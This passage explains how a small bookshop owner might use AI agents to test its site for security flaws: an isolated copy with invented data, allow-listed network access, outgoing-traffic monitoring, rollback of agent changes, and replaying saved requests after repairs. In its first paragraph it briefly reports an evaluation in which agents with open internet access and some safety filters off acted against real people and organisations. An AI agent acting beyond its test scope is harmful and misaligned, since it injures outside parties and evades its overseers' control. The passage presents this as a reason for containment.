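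The bookshop's test copy should contain invented customers and orders. It should also have a dummy payment service and no way to send email, so that testing the order form can't charge a card or contact a real customer. The owner then lists the addresses and accounts the agent may use, and configures the network to block everything else. AISI's *Incident Report* shows why both the list and the block are needed. In the July 2026 evaluation in which agents acted against real people and organisations, the agents had access to the open internet and some of their safety filters were off. AISI's security team discovered the problem through unusual data transfers out of its systems, so outgoing traffic needs monitoring even during an authorised test.

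The agent needs a limit on its requests and spending. The copy should probably not enforce the shop's usual rate limit at first, because blocked requests would make the results unreliable. The owner can test the rate limit separately.

Something other than the agent that reported a flaw should validate it before a programmer spends time on it. The agent's changes should also be undone. In the review of 111 studies that Markovic describes, the researchers want testing systems to restore every file, permission and scheduled task that an agent alters, and to measure how completely they do so. They also want tests to record account lockouts and disruption to services. Deleting the whole copy does most of the cleanup for the bookshop, but any real password the agent came across may remain in the agent's logs, so the owner should change it.

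After a repair, the owner should first repeat the exact requests that demonstrated the flaw. Running the agent again is a weaker test because it can miss a flaw that is still there. If the agent finds the flaw in 40 per cent of runs, it misses it in 60 per cent, and the chance of missing it three times in a row is 22 per cent (0.6³). The owner should also check that ordinary searches still work, including names with apostrophes such as O'Brien, and that no other page has the same mistake. The saved requests can then run as an automatic test before every release, without a language model.

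### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Agents clearly shorten the search for flaws. Theori says its scans took about 40 minutes per application, including validation, and estimates that a human tester would need at least a day. The evidence that agents shorten repairs is much weaker. Xint claims that teams using its reports patch each bug in under 30 minutes on average, but gives no data, and its researcher did not repair any of the 434 flaws in the study. At 30 minutes each, repairing them all would take 217 hours, not counting review and release. AISI found and fixed its errors within two weeks but gave no comparison with a team working without models. There seem to be no independent measurements of repair times before and after a team adopts agents.

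Further support for the view that repair is now the bottleneck comes mostly from reports by people in the field, such as HackerOne's explanation for pausing the Internet Bug Bounty. According to Help Net Security, human review was already delaying releases before AI coding became common, and the volume of generated code has made the problem worse. Wesie sees no alternative to automated review for line-by-line checks, but would keep people in charge of the overall design and of deciding which threats matter.

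If a team can repair 10 flaws a week and an agent reports 30 valid ones, the backlog grows by 20 a week, and a faster agent makes it grow faster. The team would gain more from changes that remove many flaws at once. For example, a shared database function that accepts only parameterised queries would protect every page that uses it, including pages no agent has tested.
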